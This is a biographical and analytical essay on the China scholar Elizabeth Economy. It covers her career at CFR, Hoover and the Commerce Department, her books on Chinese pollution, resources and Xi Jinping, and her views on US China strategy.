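# Elizabeth Economy: her career, her books and her views on China

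## Education and the years at the Council on Foreign Relations

Elizabeth C. Economy is an American political scientist who writes about China's environment, its politics under Xi Jinping and what its government wants from the rest of the world. She has spent most of her career in think tanks. As well as books, she writes for newspapers, testifies to Congress and consults for government agencies and companies. In 2018 Politico Magazine listed her among ten names that matter on China policy. She advised the US Commerce Secretary on China from 2021 to 2023 and is now Hargrove Senior Fellow at the Hoover Institution, where she co-chairs a programme on the United States, China and the world.

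Economy worked for about 25 years at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US membership organisation with its main office in New York. CFR holds meetings, publishes the journal *Foreign Affairs* and employs resident experts, called fellows, in a Studies Department that it describes as its think tank. Fellows research foreign policy questions and present their findings to people who might use them, without having to teach a degree programme or run a government desk. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Annual Report* (2002), the fellows published some 10 books and 20 major journal articles in the year to June 2002. On the September 11 attacks alone, they also wrote about 100 newspaper opinion pieces and made more than 1,000 radio and television appearances, besides testifying to Congress and briefing officials. Although the year was unusual, this mix of work is typical. The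 Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre at Stanford University in California, employs fellows for much the same kind of work.

### From the Soviet Union to China

Economy came late to the study of China, partly, she says, because nobody was hiring Russia specialists. She told the story in *King of the Chessboard*, a podcast that the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington made after the US-China talks in Anchorage in March 2021. She studied Russian and the Soviet Union at Swarthmore College, a liberal arts college in Pennsylvania, spent a semester of her final year in Leningrad, and graduated with an honours BA. Swarthmore College's *Elizabeth Economy '84* lists her in the class of 1984 and gives political science as the subject of all three of her degrees. She then took a master's at Stanford, again focusing on the Soviet Union. She joined the CIA just as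 Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and spent a couple of years there, becoming a Gorbachev analyst.

Economy turned from the Soviet Union to China while working on her doctorate at the University of Michigan. Her professors of Soviet politics told her that she already knew enough about the Soviet Union and might try comparing communist systems. The China specialists, including Kenneth Lieberthal, who had already taught her at Swarthmore, encouraged her to move to their field, so she started learning Chinese as a graduate student. She told CSIS that when she finished in 1994 she would still have taken a Russia job, but only China jobs were available.

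Lieberthal supervised the thesis with Michel Oksenberg. Both scholars also served in government. Oksenberg had been on the National Security Council staff under President Carter, when the United States and the People's Republic established diplomatic relations, and Lieberthal later directed Asia policy there under President Clinton. In 1988 they had published *Policy Making in China*, a book about how Beijing decides on large energy projects. *Policy Making in China* describes a state in which authority below the top leaders is split among ministries and provinces that have to bargain with one another, so an order from the centre may end up rather different by the time it is carried out. The book was an obvious place to start for a student about to write on energy and climate.

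### The thesis on climate policy

Economy's 1994 dissertation is titled *Negotiating the Terrain of Global Climate Change Policy in the Soviet Union and China*. She wanted to know how international climate negotiations and domestic arguments affect each other, in this case in two communist states where scientists, energy planners and foreign ministries argued over what their country could promise. She held a dissertation fellowship in peace and security studies from 1990, according to The Globalist's *Elizabeth C. Economy*, so she was already working on the dissertation when the Soviet Union dissolved.

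Climate change was an unusual choice of topic at the time. In *Elizabeth Economy on China, Climate Change, and the Environment*, a 2017 Carnegie Council interview, she explained that she had been interested in the role of science in policy-making, and that the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro was making governments pay attention to climate change. China's government was largely not paying attention. When she arrived in China for her research, she found scientists who could reconstruct ancient climates from tree rings, but people there did not yet know how to estimate the country's carbon emissions, without which negotiators could not really know what a promise to limit emissions would cost.

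A book that she edited with the political scientist Miranda Schreurs covered the Chinese side of the subject three years later. The chapter *Chinese policy-making and global climate change* (Schreurs and Economy, 1997) examines the scientific, energy and political debates inside China before Rio, and how foreign scientists, governments and organisations influenced them. It found that contact with the outside world greatly affected what China could consider, bringing new policy options as well as technology and money that any serious response would need. Such contact had much less effect on the binding commitments China would accept. In the negotiations, Chinese delegates kept returning to state sovereignty, the inequality between rich and poor countries, and the responsibility of the countries that had industrialised first.

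The second half held true for a long time. Economy told Carnegie Council in 2017 that China had kept refusing to take on a climate commitment, on the ground that it was a developing country, until Xi Jinping and Barack Obama announced their pledges together. The first half is harder to judge. China did gain new technology and expertise, but it was also getting richer quickly and would have acquired much of both without climate diplomacy.

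### Joining CFR

Economy taught at the University of Washington in Seattle in 1993 and 1994, then moved to New York. She says that is how she ended up at a think tank. No exact starting date is on record, but in the spring of 2021 or soon after, she told CSIS that she had been at CFR for "25, almost 26 years", which puts her arrival in about 1995.

Her early work there was largely in partnership with her old supervisor, Oksenberg. In January 1997 CFR published their report on long-term strategy towards China, *Shaping U.S.-China Relations* (Economy and Oksenberg, 1997). According to the acknowledgements, they drew much of their data and many of their ideas from a CFR study group on China and "constructive engagement", the policy of drawing China into trade and diplomacy in the hope of moderating it. The group met over about a year, and some members wrote papers. Amoco, an American oil company,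 paid for the project. These arrangements are not unusual for a think tank, but readers weighing the report's advice about engagement with China may want to know who sponsored it.

Economy also co-edited two books in these years, *The Internationalization of Environmental Protection* (1997) with Schreurs and *China Joins the World: Progress and Prospects* (1999), again with Oksenberg. The second moved from the environment to China's entry into international institutions generally. Its subject is recognisably that of her thesis on a larger scale, namely how the Chinese state handles international rules. She soon had a practical case of this when China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. CFR ran a task force on what membership would mean, with Economy as one of its two directors. Its report, *Beginning the Journey*, carries the names of Hormats, Nealer and Economy.

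### When she became director

Economy was C.V. Starr Senior Fellow and Director for Asia Studies at CFR, but sources differ on when she held the post. Aspen Security Forum's *Elizabeth Economy* dates it from 2010 to 2020. The Hoover Institution says she held it "for over a decade", and other accounts say more than two decades.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) report for the year to June 2002 lists Economy both as head of the Asia programme and as the holder of a named chair, so she cannot have first received those titles in 2010. An interview on CFR's website that November also introduced her as director, as did *Dr. Elizabeth C. Economy*, a biographical note from Congress's US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that dates from between 2008 and 2010. She was still director in February 2020, so she held the post for at least seventeen and a half years. "Over a decade" is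 therefore true but an understatement, while "more than two decades" would require an appointment by early 2000, for which there is no evidence. Whoever first wrote "more than two decades" may have been counting her whole time at CFR.

She was responsible in this post for a region as well as her own research. In 2001 and 2002, colleagues in the Asia programme ran discussion series on Japan, southern Asia and the rule of law. Economy led a study group, chaired by the former ambassador J. Stapleton Roy, on China and the environment, the subject of her first single-author book in 2004. She also directed a series of roundtables on current Asian affairs. At one of these, in February 2002, she and a colleague from Middle East studies presided over a discussion of China's Islamic opposition after September 11 and how much of a threat it was. From 2011, according to USCC's *Dr. Elizabeth Economy*,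 she ran a series that assessed the "rebalance" to Asia, the Obama administration's shift of diplomatic and military attention towards the region.

### An early forecast

As a fellow, Economy commented on news as it broke. In November 2002, the Communist Party had just named Hu Jintao its general secretary, and few Americans knew anything about him. Bernard Gwertzman interviewed her about Hu in *China's New Leader Could Prove a Political Reformer* (Economy and Gwertzman, 2002). Hu had been a protégé of Hu Yaobang, one of the party's most reform-minded leaders, but he had also cracked down on protesters in Tibet without apparent hesitation. More recently he had run the Party School, where much of the interesting debate about political reform was taking place. Economy thought that Hu might be a reformer despite his dull manner. She drew a comparison with the Soviet Union, which she had studied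 earlier, saying that nobody who knew Gorbachev's background would have predicted what he did.

It is a good warning against predicting what a leader will do from his career. But it also weakens her own case, since a spell at the Party School should not tell us much either. Hu governed for ten years without opening up the political system. Economy later defended her generation of China scholars on the CSIS podcast by arguing that Chinese society did loosen in that period. People argued about politics on the internet and called openly for reform, and there were upwards of 180,000 protests. China still seemed to her to be on the path that American supporters of engagement expected, with a growing middle class asking for more say. She says she could tell that Xi Jinping would be no reformer, but did not foresee how much he would reverse.

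Other parts of the interview have aged better. Asked about pirated software, Economy said that the central government was committed to doing more about intellectual property, but that local officials had little incentive to act. She was applying her supervisors' view of the Chinese state to the WTO. Relations with Washington had improved sharply that year, which she attributed mostly to a change of mind in the White House, which was planning a war in Iraq and needed Chinese support. She was uneasy about one American concession. The United States had put a Uyghur separatist group on its list of terrorist organisations, and she thought China's leaders now believed they had American approval to suppress separatists in Xinjiang who might or might not be terrorists.

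She also did not think the party would survive "for the long haul" without cleaner government and the rule of law. Citing the exiled labour organiser Han Dongfang, she said laid-off workers could accept losing their jobs to economic reform but protested because local officials and managers ran off with their pensions. The leadership had so far dealt with each protest separately, but she could imagine many breaking out at once, perhaps connected through the internet. Twenty-four years later the party is still in power. Her forecast is difficult to refute because it had no date, and one could say that Beijing took the danger she described seriously enough to build its internet controls around it.

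### Congress, classrooms and Davos

According to the USCC note, she had testified to Congress "on numerous occasions" by the end of the 2000s. She probably testified regularly before the commission too, since it has kept several biographies of her from different years, of the kind expert witnesses supply.

While working at CFR, she continued to teach at Columbia University and at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies, where she lectured in 1997. From 2008 to 2014 she sat on the World Economic Forum's expert panel on the future of China and became the panel's vice chair. For the next two years she sat on the Forum's panel on the United States. Her CFR staff profile, *Elizabeth C. Economy*, as archived in October 2014, listed her fields as Chinese domestic and foreign policy, US-China relations and global environmental issues, which had dropped to third place.

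### The move to Hoover

Economy moved from CFR to Hoover gradually. After her 2018 book on Xi was published, she was a distinguished visiting fellow at Hoover while still directing Asia studies at CFR in New York, according to USCC's *Elizabeth C. Economy*. In February 2020 the Asia Foundation (2020), on whose board she sat, announced that Hoover had appointed her a senior fellow, effective 1 September.

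She gave up the directorship that year but kept her connection to CFR. In the 2021 podcast she spoke of having joined Hoover "as well", and a biographical note at the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) in Philadelphia lists her as a senior fellow at Hoover and senior fellow for China studies at CFR, with the directorship as a former post. Some time after the podcast, she took a two-year leave from Hoover to advise Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in Washington.

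## Her books on China's environment, resources and politics

While running CFR's Asia programme, Economy wrote three books about China, on pollution (2004), raw materials (2014) and Xi Jinping (2018). In all of them she considers how much control Beijing has over Chinese officials and companies. In 2004 she thought it had too little to stop them poisoning a river, but by 2018 she was worried about how much control Xi had acquired.

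### The River Runs Black

In *The River Runs Black* (2004, second edition 2010), Economy argues that China tried to protect its environment the same way it had made itself richer. Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms gave local officials wide freedom to act, let in private business and foreigners, and left Beijing with only weak control. This worked for growth, which local officials wanted anyway, but not for pollution control, because the officials who were supposed to close a dirty factory also needed the jobs it provided. A few rich cities with strong leaders and foreign connections reduced their pollution, while it worsened in most of the country.

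Beijing could do little about this from the centre. In *China's Challenge* (2004), an extract from the book published in The Globalist, Economy points out that China had roughly five times as many people as the United States but a central environmental bureaucracy one-twentieth the size. Foreign firms supplied pollution controls, but local managers often preferred not to use them because they cost money to run. Beijing relied on campaigns instead of enforcing the rules every day, a habit she traces back through Mao to the emperors.

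Her main case is the Huai River in eastern China, which supplies water to over 150 million people. Tens of thousands of small paper mills, tanneries and chemical works had grown up along it. After a first pollution disaster in 1974, Beijing created offices to protect the river but gave them no money and no real authority. In July 1994, some factories emptied their waste tanks into the river. The river turned black, almost 26 million pounds of fish died, and thousands of people needed treatment for dysentery and vomiting. Beijing sent a senior official, Song Jian, to investigate. When a peasant offered him a glass of river water, Song took a sip, told the local officials to finish the glass, and said he would have them fired if they did not clean up the river.

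Nearly a thousand factories then reportedly closed or moved, and the premier promised that the Huai River would run clear by 2000. But the US Embassy reported that 40 percent of the closed factories reopened within two years. Some small mills banded together to count as large ones, which the rules allowed, and others shut by day and ran at night. The city of Fuyang won a national "Clean Industry City" title in 1999, after factories shut off their waste outlets and flushed their pipes with clean water before inspections. The following May, ten residents collapsed beside the city's main sewage channel and six died. Fuyang had spent almost $600,000 on gates to control when wastewater flowed into the Huai, but would not spend the $30 million needed to clean it.

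In January 2001 the head of the national environment agency announced that the Huai was fit for drinking and fishing. That July, heavy rain flushed more than 38 billion gallons of filthy water into it. The case supports Economy's argument because Beijing knew about the problem, set deadlines and sent a senior official to reprimand people. It still failed because almost everyone at lower levels had a reason to fake the results.

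Reviewers disagreed about the rest of the book. In a 2007 review for H-Energy, part of a scholarly network, the historian Thomas Mullaney advised readers to skip the first half. He objected that Economy explained modern pollution with clichés about Chinese culture that historians had been questioning for thirty years, such as a Confucian hostility to independent inquiry. Her survey of Chinese thought about nature gives Confucianism three pages and Buddhism five sentences. He also complained that she relied almost entirely on English-language secondary sources. However, George Fish, in *A Massive Destruction of Nature* (2005), a review for a socialist magazine, credited her with using Chinese sources and interviews as well. Fish objected instead that she expected markets and foreign capital to repair damage they had helped to cause.

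Mullaney is probably right about the history, but it does not matter very much. Local officials had enough to lose from closing a paper mill in 1995 to explain the Huai River's pollution without reference to Confucius. Mullaney praised the book's second half, on local government, legal loopholes and citizens who had nowhere to report pollution. The book won a 2005 prize from the International Convention of Asia Scholars, according to the Hoover Institution.

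### What she expected pollution to do to Chinese politics

Economy thought that environmental activism might eventually change China's political system, as it had helped to do in Eastern Europe. Under communist rule there, environmental groups were one of the few places where citizens could organise, so people who wanted other changes joined them. She saw something similar starting in China. At *Environmental NGOs in China*, a 2005 roundtable held in Washington by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, she said that more than 2,000 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had registered in about a decade. They had begun with safe subjects like wildlife and moved on to opposing dams. One organiser, Yu Xiaogang, took villagers facing displacement by a dam to meet people whom earlier dams had displaced, and was nearly arrested for it.

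She told Congress that such groups had become "a significant force for political reform", a remark that Scientific American's *A Force for Change* quoted. She also saw that they were weak, because most of their money came from abroad and a political shift could shut them down.

The book ends with three possible futures, in which China goes green as its politics open up, carries on as before, or suffers an environmental meltdown. She did not say which was most likely, and her former supervisor Lieberthal called her agnostic in a comment for the Council on Foreign Relations' launch announcement (2004). The worst case, reprinted as The Globalist's *Will China Face an Environmental Meltdown?* (2004), starts with economic growth well below 7 percent. Officials protect jobs and stop investing in waste treatment, laid-off workers and migrants protest, and the government responds with repression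 and perhaps a manufactured crisis over Taiwan. A disaster such as the collapse of the Three Gorges Dam might then lead people to protest against the regime.

Nothing like this has happened, though growth has been below 7 percent for most of the past decade. Air pollution improved because of public pressure, roughly as Economy would have expected. In 2009 she told Congress in *Human Rights and the Rule of Law in China* that China had twenty of the world's thirty most polluted cities. By then the middle class had started to protest. In 2007, as she recalled in the 2017 Carnegie Council interview, 10,000 to 15,000 people marched through Xiamen against a planned chemical plant. In 2012 and 2013 the anger spread online. China's leaders first replied that the problem had taken thirty years to create and would take thirty more to solve, but public pressure made them act sooner.

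Many eastern coastal cities now have bluer skies, according to China Books Review (2026), while air pollution in the south and west has increased. The regional patchwork that Economy described in 2004 therefore remains. In 2017 she noticed that the coast was getting clean first. Perhaps 22 plants to turn coal into chemicals were planned for the interior at the time, and together they would emit as much carbon dioxide as Germany.

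Her political hopes have been less well met. According to a summary of her 2007 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Great Leap Backward?*, really improving China's environment would take "revolutionary bottom-up political and economic reforms". Air quality on the coast has improved without such reforms. Xi's government put Party committees into NGOs and, from January 2017, required foreign groups to register with the Ministry of Public Security and get permission for every activity. By March 2018 only a little over 330 had registered, about four percent of those that had been working in China. That must have hurt a Chinese movement that depended on foreign money.

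Economy has only partly revised her view. She said in 2017 that many supposedly new policies were old, since China was already grading officials on their environmental record in the mid-1990s. But she thought Xi's leadership was the first to take the problem seriously. She had also heard that officials translated parts of her book for the leaders in power in 2004, who were very unhappy with it.

### By All Means Necessary

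In *By All Means Necessary* (2014), Economy and Michael Levi, an energy specialist at CFR, examined Chinese companies' pursuit of resources abroad. China needed more energy, metal, water and farmland than it had at home, and its government helped companies to get them. Carnegie Council's *By All Means Necessary* (2014), the record of a talk by Economy and Levi, lists the tools as diplomacy, backroom deals, cheap loans and cheap labour. Caixin's *By All Means Necessary* (2014) notes that the two reject the idea that soaring prices and environmental damage everywhere were inevitable, although many people expected both.

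In a roundtable on the book, Hughes, Houser and colleagues (2014) report that Chinese oil consumption rose from 216,000 barrels a day to over 10.7 million in about half a century. To show the effect on prices, the authors open with a commodity trader from Omaha who bid $100 a barrel for Oklahoma crude in January 2008, taking the oil price to a record. Analysts already explained such prices by saying that China was growing at double-digit rates and the world was running short of oil.

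The analysts had a point, because a huge new buyer pushes up the price of something that takes years to produce. But high prices also fund new wells and lead people to use less. Oil passed $140 in the summer of 2008 and fell below $40 that December, while China's economy was still growing. Later in 2014, after the book came out, the price roughly halved in six months, partly because years of high prices had funded a boom in American shale oil. Both falls support Economy and Levi's view over predictions of endless scarcity.

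The countries that sold to China had more to complain about. Economy said in 2017 that Chinese companies tend to behave abroad as they do at home, so companies that had never had to protect rivers in China did not do so in Africa. Many skipped environmental surveys and had a poor reputation for how they treated workers. The state was not always in charge. For example, several thousand small-scale Chinese gold miners had gone to Ghana and were digging without regard for the environment. Chinese companies answered that they obeyed local rules, but this offers little reassurance where the rules are weak.

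Some companies did learn from the protests they faced. This is part of what the authors meant when they said, in an interview excerpted by China Digital Times, that the quest was in some ways changing China as much as the world. Paul Nash, reviewing *By All Means Necessary*, quotes their conclusion that other countries cannot determine the outcome but can help to make it "as broadly benign—or even beneficial—as possible".

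Reviewers liked the book, with reservations. Howard French, in the Wall Street Journal in 2014, found it "mostly dry" but richly informed. The *Foreign Affairs* reviewer, in a passage reprinted by the bookseller AbeBooks, thought the authors avoided both alarm and complacency and left the impression that American policy towards Beijing needed no fundamental change. The reviewer did not mean this as a complaint, but it looks like one now, since four years later Economy herself was telling Washington to be more restrictive. The book is also mostly about China as a buyer, while other countries now have to worry about China as a seller too, because it dominates the supply chains for solar panels, batteries and electric cars.

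### The Third Revolution

Economy describes three Chinese revolutions in *The Third Revolution: Xi Jinping and the New Chinese State* (2018) and in *China's New Revolution* (2018), the *Foreign Affairs* essay she adapted from it. Mao's revolution in the 1940s created the communist party-state. From the late 1970s, Deng carried out what he called a second revolution, with economic reform at home and a low profile abroad. The third combines Xi's slowing, and in many cases reversal, of Deng's "reform and opening up" with his effort to promote the principles of the resulting system around the world.

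Her evidence begins with Xi's personal power. The few men on the Politburo Standing Committee had shared authority for over three decades. Within a few years Xi took over the most important policy committees and got generals, provincial leaders and the media to pledge loyalty to him. His anticorruption campaign disciplined more than 400,000 officials in 2016, up from about 150,000 in 2012, and it removed rivals as well as corrupt officials. In 2017 the Party wrote his name and ideology into its constitution, an honour that she says only Mao had received before. In March 2018 the government abolished the president's two-term limit.

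The Party's power grew along with Xi's. Every Chinese firm has a Party committee, whose role had been rather vague in recent years. Under Xi, managers had to ask it for advice on all major decisions and sometimes for approval. The Party also planned to take small stakes in media and technology companies. Police detained a man for five days for sending a WeChat group a joke about an official's rumoured love affair. Economy expected a national "social credit" system by 2020 that would punish people for joining a protest or playing too many video games. The system China built is patchier than she expected, and much of it deals with businesses and unpaid debts.

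Xi also restricted foreign influence. Besides the NGO law, Economy points to new controls on moving money out of the country, a campaign against software that bypasses internet censorship, and Made in China 2025, a plan for Chinese firms to supply as much as 80 percent of the home market in ten industries. In her example of electric cars, carmakers had to use batteries from factories that had been running in China for more than a year, which in effect shut out the big Japanese and South Korean suppliers. This gave Chinese carmakers fewer batteries to choose from in the short run, but Economy warned that policies that look irrational in a market economy often have a long-term purpose in China. She was right in this case, given China's present position in batteries.

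This is the basis for her claim that China is, for the first time, "an illiberal state seeking leadership in a liberal world order". By illiberal she means roughly that the state controls information, politics and business in ways that a liberal government could not. China had been illiberal since 1949, but she thought its attempt to lead was new. Xi praised openness at international summits while putting up regulatory barriers at home, and his government trained officials in Ethiopia and Sudan to manage public opinion. Economy doubted that this was full leadership, because China seldom put other countries' interests ahead of its own. She took the subject further in *The World According to China*.

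### A break under Xi, or an older strategy?

*The Third Revolution* was shortlisted for the Lionel Gelber Prize for books on foreign affairs. The main challenge to its account of Xi comes from Rush Doshi's *The Long Game* (2021). Doshi says that analysts increasingly attribute China's assertiveness to Xi's personality. He calls this "a mistaken notion" that ignores a long-standing consensus in the Party, though he does not single Economy out.

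Doshi uses Party documents, memoirs and officials' daily records to argue that China has had a grand strategy since the end of the Cold War, a deliberate plan that coordinates military, economic and political means. From 1989 to 2008, China tried to blunt American power in Asia without attracting attention. It bought submarines, mines and missiles that could keep the US Navy away, and put off buying aircraft carriers. The 2008 financial crisis convinced China's leaders that the United States was weaker, so they began to build their own regional order, with carriers, overseas bases and new institutions. After Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans elected Donald Trump, they extended the effort to the whole world. If this is right, China's strategy depends on how strong Beijing thinks the United States is, and an important change came four years before Xi took power.

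Economy accepts a good deal of this. In her 2018 essay, she wrote that Xi had accelerated a shift in foreign policy that Hu Jintao began. When CSIS asked her about Doshi's argument in 2021, she traced the wish to restore China's greatness back to Sun Yat-sen, who died in 1925. Earlier leaders had also claimed Taiwan and the South China Sea, but she said Xi was acting on the claims and was willing to put up with far more turmoil and foreign hostility. She also thought none of his predecessors had anything like his vision of leading a reform of global governance. China used to break international agreements while seeming to try to keep them, whereas Xi wanted the agreements to reflect Chinese values. She could not see how to explain the difference between Hu and Xi if any Chinese leader would have done the same.

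Doshi and Economy are partly explaining different things. Doshi's subject is foreign strategy, not the end of term limits or a man's arrest over a joke, and it is hard to see how a change in American power could have caused either. So his argument does little to weaken the domestic half of Economy's case.

Knowing when the global ambitions began would help with the foreign half. Doshi dates them from about 2016, but in 2014 Xi was already saying that China should be able to construct "international playgrounds" and make the rules for the games played on them. That counts against Doshi's date, though he could fairly reply that one speech is not a strategy, since he looks for agreement between authoritative texts, the capabilities of security institutions and what the state does. Internal documents from Hu's last years would be better evidence. If they show that the leadership was already planning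 to take charge of reforming global institutions, Xi inherited the plan. Economy is right if the idea appears only after 2012 and colleagues argued against it.

Appetite for risk is harder to test, because a confident party and a reckless leader behave in much the same way while things are going well. In 2021 Economy was surprised that China had not softened its "wolf warrior" diplomacy, its diplomats' combative style, even though it was making China unpopular and leading Chinese scholars had advised against it. She took this as evidence about Xi. But Doshi would also expect boldness in 2021, when Beijing thought the United States was in decline. A useful test would be a period when Beijing wrote in its own documents that American power was recovering. Doshi would then expect more caution, whereas Economy's description of Xi suggests that he would press on. A change of leader would be an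 even better test, but Xi took a third term as Party leader in 2022.

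## Commerce Department service, present roles and advice on US policy

In 2018 Economy urged Washington to be more restrictive towards China. In 2021 she became senior adviser for China to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department writes many of the US restrictions on China.

The Commerce Department helps American companies sell abroad but also restricts what they can sell, and these two jobs conflict when the customer is Chinese. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, which limit the sale of specified goods and technology to other countries. Nazak Nikakhtar, who was acting head of the bureau under President Trump, said that career staff found it hard to switch from promoting exports to restricting them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Biden, Trump Officials Say More Actions Expected to Constrain China Tech* (2024). The restricting side grew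 under President Biden because the technology his administration worried about most was advanced computer chips, which American companies design and sell. In May 2023 The Wire China, a business magazine, ran a feature on how the department had become central to China policy.

### When she was in office

Economy's biographies date her Commerce Department service to 2021–2023 without giving months. When the Hoover Institution interviewed her for *Uncommon Knowledge* in the week after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the host, Peter Robinson, said that she had returned from Washington a week earlier after a two-year leave. So she left around the end of September 2023 and probably started in the autumn of 2021, unless "two years" is a round number. The podcast *Democracy Paradox* still described her as the serving adviser in December 2022.

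Going by these dates, she probably arrived after the department's first measures against Chinese organisations under Biden, which added them to the Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to sell to the foreign organisations on this list. ICAS's *Gina Raimondo, Secretary of Commerce* records that the department added seven Chinese supercomputing centres in April 2021 for supporting the military. In July it added 34 more entities, including 14 Chinese ones that it accused of enabling repression and surveillance in Xinjiang. But Economy was in office for the two events people remember best, the chip controls of October 2022 and Raimondo's trip to China in August 2023.

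### What the department did

The chip controls applied to all of China, whereas earlier restrictions had mostly named particular buyers. Sellers now needed a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips or much of the equipment for making advanced chips, and Americans needed one to help Chinese factories make them. Schneider (2022), in *ChinaTalk*, put the new rules at more than 100 pages and asked whether they would stop China from getting below 14 nanometres, a rough measure of how advanced a chip is. The following August, while Raimondo was in China, the Chinese company Huawei began selling a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip, which showed that the rules had not stopped it. Controls can still slow a country without stopping it, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes the goal of these controls as slowing Chinese innovation, particularly where it would help the military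 catch up.

A more serious worry is that the controls could make war more likely. Robinson read Economy a comparison by the historian Niall Ferguson, who thought cutting China off from high-end chips looked a lot like cutting Japan off from oil in 1941, before it attacked Pearl Harbor. Economy replied that Xi had talked about unifying with Taiwan since he came to power and that his reason was sovereignty, not technology. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the controls gave Xi his motive, but it doesn't rule out that they could affect his timing.

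Raimondo maintained that controls and trade could coexist. McDonald (2023) reported in *Gina Raimondo’s double message to China* that she spent four days in Beijing and Shanghai in late August 2023, where Chinese leaders asked her to ease the technology controls and she refused. She also pointed out that about 99 percent of US-China trade was not subject to export controls, according to Radio Free Asia's *US’s Gina Raimondo concludes China visit on mixed notes* (2023). That figure is a poor measure of how much the controls matter, since the department had deliberately picked a small part of the trade that China could not easily replace.

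The two governments agreed to exchange information about how the United States enforces its export controls, to set up a working group on trade and investment, and to have their commerce chiefs meet every year. A week earlier, the department had taken 27 Chinese companies off a list that limited their access to US technology. The Washington Times (2023) quoted Mary Kissel, a former adviser to Trump's secretary of state Mike Pompeo, who called Raimondo's approach "exactly backward". Other critics noted that Beijing was welcoming American officials while still refusing to reopen direct talks between the two militaries. CSIS's *Secretary Raimondo Goes to China* found few tangible results from any of that year's four visits by senior US officials, though slightly more from Raimondo's than from the others.

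### Her own part

Economy's title suggests that she advised on all of this, but her advice is not on public record, and it is unclear whether she went on the trip. Her title alone is not enough reason to credit or blame her for the chip controls, which were the job of the Bureau of Industry and Security under Alan Estevez. He discussed the bureau's work in CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology* (2024). Raimondo also had at least one other adviser on China. 21st Century China Center's *Ted Dean* describes an adviser responsible for international affairs generally who travelled with the secretary and also advised on China policy.

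Economy has talked several times about a project with American companies under the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF), a Biden initiative that set common rules for 14 countries but, unlike an ordinary trade deal, did not cut tariffs. In *Beyond Managed Competition*, the record of a talk (Economy, 2024), she says "we did" the project and describes getting 14 technology companies to offer digital training to women and girls in the poorer member countries. Fiji's trade minister was delighted because four companies that would not normally have bothered with so small a market would now train people there.

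She understated the size of the project when she gave the total as 500,000 training opportunities. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, each company promised at least that many by 2032, which makes seven million. The department later announced that the companies had already delivered 10.9 million. But *Commerce Department Launches the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity (IPEF) Upskilling Initiative* had promised in its headline to reach seven million women and girls, and by then the number was only 5.2 million. An online course also counts as an opportunity, and we do not know how much anyone learned.

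She also describes teaching American companies about the risks of depending on the Chinese market. In *Coercion and Countermoves*, a Hoover Institution podcast from the winter of 2024–25, she said that this work at Commerce and, she thought, at the State Department had "a pretty profound impact". She was assessing work she took part in, and its impact would be hard to separate from that of China's slowing economy and treatment of foreign firms, which also gave companies reasons to be careful.

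Economy left Washington impressed by American business. She told Robinson that some people in the administration had not expected companies to act as patriots, but that big multinationals kept offering to help and said they would follow export controls if the government was clear and consistent. I would be more cautious about the controls, because a company can follow clear rules and still defeat much of their purpose. After October 2022, the chip designer Nvidia made slightly weaker chips for China that fell just inside the limits. This was legal, and Commerce tightened the limits a year later, shortly after Economy left.

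### Her present roles

Economy's undated Hoover profile lists her Hargrove fellowship and her post as co-chair of the programme on the United States and China. It says she reviews books on East Asia for *Foreign Affairs* and sits on Swarthmore's board of managers. She is also on the boards of the National Committee on US-China Relations, which runs exchanges between the two countries, and the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation that gives grants to democracy groups abroad, mostly with money from Congress. A biography on a Hoover Institution podcast page confirms the reviewing and the last two boards. That page dates from 18 November 2025 or later, since it cites a report from that day. The American Academy in Berlin also listed her as a trustee of the Asia Foundation in autumn 2023, but the later biographies omit this, so she has probably stepped down.

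She is also a principal at WestExec Advisors, a Washington consultancy founded by former government officials, which advises companies on geopolitical risk. The firm's undated page about her gives the years of her Commerce service, so she was in the role after leaving government. According to the page, she regularly consults for both government agencies and companies.

Since about the end of 2024 she has hosted *China Considered*, a Hoover Institution podcast in which she interviews officials, scholars, journalists and activists. In *China, The US, And The Contest For The Indo-Pacific*, released on 5 November 2026, she talked to Isaac Kardon, a specialist on China's maritime strategy who has written for Hoover's Global Commons project. Her guests disagree about what the United States should do. Earlier that year they included Miles Yu, who advised Pompeo on China, and Kurt Campbell, who coordinated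 Asia policy in Biden's White House. She often finishes with quick questions, such as how likely a breakthrough in US-China relations is on a scale of one to ten.

Some of Economy's guests give reasons to think that China is weaker than it looks. Logan Wright, of the research firm Rhodium Group, argued in the Hoover Institution's *Broken China* (2026) that Chinese banks keep rolling over loans to unproductive state firms, which leaves too little money for industries that could drive growth. Economy does not think Washington should relax because of such weaknesses. In November 2024, she had already warned against assuming that China's setbacks were permanent or that they would change Xi's long-term goals.

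### What she thinks US strategy lacks

Within weeks of leaving the Biden administration, Economy mildly criticised its China policy. In the Robinson interview, she praised the administration for investing at home, repairing relations with allies and modernising export controls. But she thought that "managed competition", as it called its approach, was not a clear objective.

She developed the criticism with Melanie Hart in *America's China Strategy Is Incomplete*, an essay published on 14 January 2025, six days before Trump returned to office. Both had been explaining in public what they thought the strategy lacked. According to The Wire China's *Melanie Hart on Countering Chinese Coercion* (2025), Hart had established the State Department's playbook for dealing with Chinese economic pressure on other countries, and now directs the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub.

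In the November 2024 talk, Economy described Biden's policy as nine parts competition to one part cooperation, and said that trying to out-compete China is too narrow an aim. Xi has a picture of the whole international system and China's place in it, and she wants the United States to have one too. First it would have to settle arguments at home about whether it still wants to lead, and whether to reduce risky dependence on China or cut most economic ties. Some members of Congress, she said, see no advantage even in Starbucks selling lattes there. She also wants a consistent rule on human rights, since the United States has removed some African countries from a trade programme over their abuses while working with other repressive governments that it needs.

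Others had noticed the missing objective. ChinaFile's *Does America Have an End Game on China?* (2023) asked what success would look like and quoted Campbell's own warning that "competition is not itself a strategy". The people running the policy therefore knew about the problem, and may have left the goal vague because Americans did not agree on one. If so, a better strategy document would not help much.

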